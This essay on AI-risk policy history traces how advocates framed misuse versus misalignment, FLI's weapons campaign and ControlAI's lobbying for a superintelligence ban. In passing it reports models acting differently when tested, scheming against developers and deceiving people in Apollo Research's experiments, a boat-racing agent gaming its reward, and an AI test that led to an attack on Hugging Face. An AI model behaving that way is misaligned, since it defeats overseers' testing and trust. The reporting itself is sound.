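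Misuse is easier to test than misalignment, which explains the companies' delay better than the 2018 report does. A company can ask a model for help with a pathogen and have a biologist judge the answer, but a model with bad goals may behave well whenever someone is testing it. Experiments that showed models scheming against their developers, such as those of the testing group Apollo Research in December 2024, came after the first frameworks. The 2018 report is hard to blame because several of Anthropic's founders had already worked on alignment for years.

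The vocabulary of the pre-2020 policy work has lasted better than its priorities. The International AI Safety Report divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which is close to the division into misuse, accidents and structural risks that Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed in 2019. It lists loss of control under malfunctions, alongside biased and unreliable products. A minister who reads only the headings could still mistake loss of control for a product-quality problem, as they could when it was called an "accident" risk.

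The evidence of a lasting focus on misuse is better in diplomacy. A G7 ministerial declaration in 2026 mentioned cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons but left out loss of control. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and emphasized weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse in the announcement. Yet Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, told the Munich Security Conference at the time that risks might also come "from the models themselves", and that losing control of AGI would be catastrophic. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez quotes the speech, which she shows to politicians.

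The institute kept working on misalignment under its new name. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked how the government defined loss of control. The minister Kanishka Narayan replied in March that many experts took the possibility seriously and referred to the institute's research, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Putting "security" in the institute's name therefore did not stop the government from considering misalignment, though it may have reduced press coverage of the subject.

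### Relations with the armed forces

Some people had warned Aguirre that FLI's campaign against autonomous weapons could make defense officials wary of everyone who worried about advanced AI, but American officials evidently distinguished between people who wanted to ban the weapons and people who wanted to study AI's risks. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, rejected a global ban on the weapons, but one of its commissioners was Jason Matheny, CSET's first director and a former FHI researcher. Gregory Allen, who had helped write the 2018 report, had by then become head of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

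Anthropic's blacklisting in 2026 is the clearest case of real damage, but it resulted from the company's contract terms, not FLI's campaign. It also reflects a disagreement that different wording would not have resolved. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) reports that at a congressional roundtable that April, John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that an AI system might stop American forces from taking lethal action because it had reached a "moral" conclusion. The campaigners also feared losing control of military AI, but their concern was that it would fire without anyone's permission.

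FLI's reputation does not seem to have deterred Des Browne, a former British defense secretary, from endorsing a campaign against superintelligence. The campaign's website, ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, displays his statement beside Aguirre's. But he left the defense ministry in 2008, so his endorsement is weak evidence about officials who are now buying drones.

### What the public pictured

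A survey taken in June 2018, seven months after "Slaughterbots" came out, suggests that the film did not teach the public to equate AI risk with killer drones, even though it reached far more people than anything FLI wrote about misalignment.

For *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults about 13 AI governance problems. Each person rated five problems, chosen at random, on how likely they were to affect large numbers of people within ten years and how important it was for governments and technology companies to manage them.

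Respondents ranked data privacy, cyberattacks, surveillance and digital manipulation highest. Autonomous weapons ranked lower, and respondents thought they were more likely to affect people in other countries than to affect Americans. Making AI systems safe and aligned with human values ranked in the middle for likelihood, and critical failures of AI systems ranked near the bottom, though respondents considered all 13 problems important. About half trusted the US military to develop AI in the public interest, roughly as many as trusted university researchers. Given these answers, the public was probably not preoccupied with killer robots.

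Cyberattacks, surveillance and manipulation were also the main subjects of the 2018 report outside its chapter on physical attacks. The report focused on problems that people already cared about, or had recently come to care about because of the news. Zhang and Dafoe noted heavy media coverage of these subjects at the time, and the scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data had broken three months before the survey.

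Concern about extinction has remained low compared with other worries about AI, and it came last in every demographic group in a 2025 Seismic Foundation poll, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The weapons campaign probably didn't cause this. García Martínez found that some British politicians had trouble taking AI seriously at all, and one staff member told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". Other politicians assumed an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against people, a misunderstanding much older than FLI.

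### What the authors did next

In 2018 Brundage expected that work on nearer problems would produce people who knew how to make AI policy and were already known to officials. His co-authors' careers went as he expected, though more of them went to work for companies than for governments.

Clark and Amodei left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic, and in July 2023 Clark spoke at the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI. Dafoe joined Google DeepMind and was one of three people who introduced its safety framework. Helen Toner helped set up CSET and sat on OpenAI's board until late 2023, when she and three other directors dismissed Altman, who returned within days. Carrick Flynn lost a Democratic primary for Congress in Oregon in 2022. Brundage left OpenAI in 2024 and started an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies. Matheny, who did not work on the report, went from CSET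 to the White House and then became president of RAND, a research organization with close ties to the Pentagon.

These people were talented and well connected before 2018, and many would have found influential jobs anyway. The report's contribution was probably smaller and more practical. They had worked on it with security specialists, and some later worked together again on the 2023 paper about evaluations. The weapons campaign also left useful contacts. Hassabis and Bengio both signed FLI's 2018 pledge on lethal autonomous weapons and the May 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. FLI and its allies had been in touch with both men for years, though nobody can show that the first signature led to the second.

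It is less clear that the people who gained access used it to talk about misalignment. Amodei signed the extinction statement in May 2023, but when he testified to a Senate subcommittee that July, he asked the senators to concentrate on the danger that AI would help people make biological weapons within two or three years. At the same hearing, Stuart Russell talked about controlling AGI. One purpose of gaining officials' trust was to be able to raise harder subjects later, and Amodei still put the familiar one first, though he may well have been right about which danger was closer.

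### Whether governments would have listened earlier

The 2018 survey gives some support to the view that a direct message would have worked. Zhang and Dafoe also asked about machines that could do almost all economically important tasks better than people. The median respondent put the chance of such machines by 2028 at 54%. About a third expected their effect on humanity to be bad, including 12% who thought it would be extremely bad, possibly leading to extinction. About a quarter expected it to be good. A politician who raised the subject would have found many voters already inclined to believe in the danger, even if few thought about it often.

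Britain's National AI Strategy of September 2021, published more than a year before ChatGPT's release, said the government took seriously the "long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". This is evidence that officials could take misalignment seriously before they had seen an impressive chatbot. It also supports the case for working quietly with advisers, since no public campaign had demanded the statement, although little followed from it until 2023.

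The field had also kept its discussions private partly because it feared that open alarm would start a race. Transformer points out that Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which made the case for AI risk directly to a large audience, was part of the motivation for founding OpenAI, and OpenAI's later history makes that fear look reasonable. But the race began anyway, and the public had less warning of it.

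### ControlAI and the British Parliament

ControlAI, a London campaign group, has tested the direct approach more thoroughly than anyone else. Its staff tell lawmakers that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction and ask them to sign a public statement. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, García Martínez, one of its advisers, briefed more than 70 members of the British Parliament and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. About one in three signed, although people had warned ControlAI that no lawmaker would sign anything so strongly worded.

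lgonza reports in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* that the campaign had 125 signatories by May 5, 2026, after more than 160 meetings. About half of the lawmakers who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting, and others signed without one. Ninety-three of the 125 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords. By August, ControlAI also reported that it had more than 30 Canadian supporters and had briefed over 400 lawmakers in four countries.

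lgonza and a co-author compared this with eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, which wants a law on climate and nature, won the support of 246 parliamentarians in five and a half years, or about 45 a year. ControlAI's rate was about 94 a year, with roughly three people doing the work and no existing contacts in Parliament. Friends of the Earth did better with a much larger staff. Its "Big Ask" campaign won signatures from 412 members of Parliament and led to the Climate Change Act within three and a half years. The comparison comes from members of a group that works with ControlAI, as they acknowledge, but the numbers are impressive for a subject that most lawmakers had never heard of.

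Signing the statement commits a lawmaker to less than the briefings might suggest. It reports that scientists and company heads have called preventing extinction from AI a global priority. Signatories themselves say that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and they ask the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI, but they do not ask for a ban. Most signatories also held little power. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI.

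### Why this cannot settle the question for 2017

ControlAI's results show what lawmakers would do after ChatGPT. Someone making the same case in 2017 would have had much less to show them.

García Martínez says that when she simply tells people AI poses an extinction risk, they ask how, and she lacks the authority to convince them. So she first shows them the 2023 statement and its signatures from Nobel Prize winners and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Nobody could have produced such a document in 2017, when Etzioni and other prominent researchers were calling such fears a distraction and the White House had recently consulted experts who thought general AI was decades away.

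Her other evidence is just as recent. She describes Apollo's experiments, in which models deceived people to pursue a goal they had been given. In 2017 a campaigner would have had to rely on cases such as OpenAI's boat-racing game, in which a trained program went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. That case illustrates the same problem but would have frightened few ministers. Lawmakers had also never used a chatbot and had no government promise of regulation to endorse.

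The political climate has continued to change. In September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley demanded answers from OpenAI about a test that had led to an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and about other cases of "AI models going rogue" (IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Because the attack had already happened, he could ask about it without relying on a theory of superintelligence.

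Part of ControlAI's experience also applies to the years before 2020. Experienced people predicted that politicians would recoil from the word "extinction", and they were wrong. In 2017, their predecessors had made similar predictions with little evidence beyond some dismissive replies to the White House. Testing those predictions with three advisers and a lot of emails would have cost very little compared with the $55 million that Open Philanthropy spent on CSET. Such a trial might have failed, or fed the fear of a race, which worried Brundage. But nobody ran one, and it is fairer to criticize the AI-risk organizations for that than to claim they would have succeeded.

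### The argument in 2026

In February 2026 Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's plan, argued in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* that most policy groups were still making the old mistake of almost never mentioning extinction plainly to politicians. They worry about seeming respectable, he wrote, when the real obstacle is that most politicians have never heard of the problem. His "spectre" is the habit of always finding a clever reason to do something other than tell people the truth. Each alternative, such as testing models or campaigning about present harms, is defensible on its own, he argued, but together they left the field "10 years too late" in informing the public.

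Some evidence supports his charge. In 2026 around ten civil society organizations, most of which had signed an appeal for international limits on AI, sent an international consultation a joint submission that named no specific risk, because they feared that officials who disagreed about one risk would stop reading. Brundage had recommended similar caution in 2017, but by 2026 the heads of AI companies had been warning about extinction for three years.

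Alfour's critics replied that he had proved less than he claimed. One counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the 112 signatories at the time. The critic looked up five of them and found that only one had said anything about superintelligence. Thirty-three members had recently signed a motion critical of AI, which suggested that such signatures are easy to get. The one speech about superintelligence also drew heavily on Apollo's experiments, the kind of technical work that Alfour had called a diversion. This last point damages his argument most, because ControlAI's own briefings depend on the same research and on the 2023 statement.

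Others think gradual groundwork succeeded. They say extinction became a respectable concern so quickly after ChatGPT because two decades of work had produced researchers, organizations and sympathetic experts who were ready to explain it. This is a persuasive explanation of 2023, but the whole field did that work. The people who wrote about misalignment for 20 years contributed at least as much as those who wrote about drones and fraud.

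Before its current campaign, ControlAI worked on deepfakes, partly, Alfour says, because it needed funding to get started. Oliver Habryka, who had earlier criticized FLI's weapons campaign, called the deepfake campaign misleading and suspected that its real purpose was to slow down AI. Alfour denied that it had misled anyone. The dispute suggests that when a group known for one fear campaigns about another, people may doubt its sincerity even if it is sincere, though the harm this does is hard to measure.

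Some campaigners now want more attention to present harms, for reasons similar to Brundage's. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns about extinction, told Transformer that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination", by which he meant jobs, children's safety and data centers. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that a popular movement built on such issues would eventually drop the issue of extinction. In 2015, Bostrom expressed much the same fear about privacy, unemployment and weapons.

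FLI now combines the two approaches. It still campaigns for a weapons treaty, but it also states its larger worry about superintelligence openly. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. More than 130,000 people signed it. Tegmark and Aguirre later testified about superintelligence to the Canadian Parliament, as did MIRI's Malo Bourgon, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). FLI also endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose other supporters include actors, teachers and Christian leaders.

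Legislators have begun to propose what FLI asked for. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). That month the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a similar bill in Britain, which ControlAI had drafted. Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government declined, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills of this kind rarely become law. Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the government was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security.
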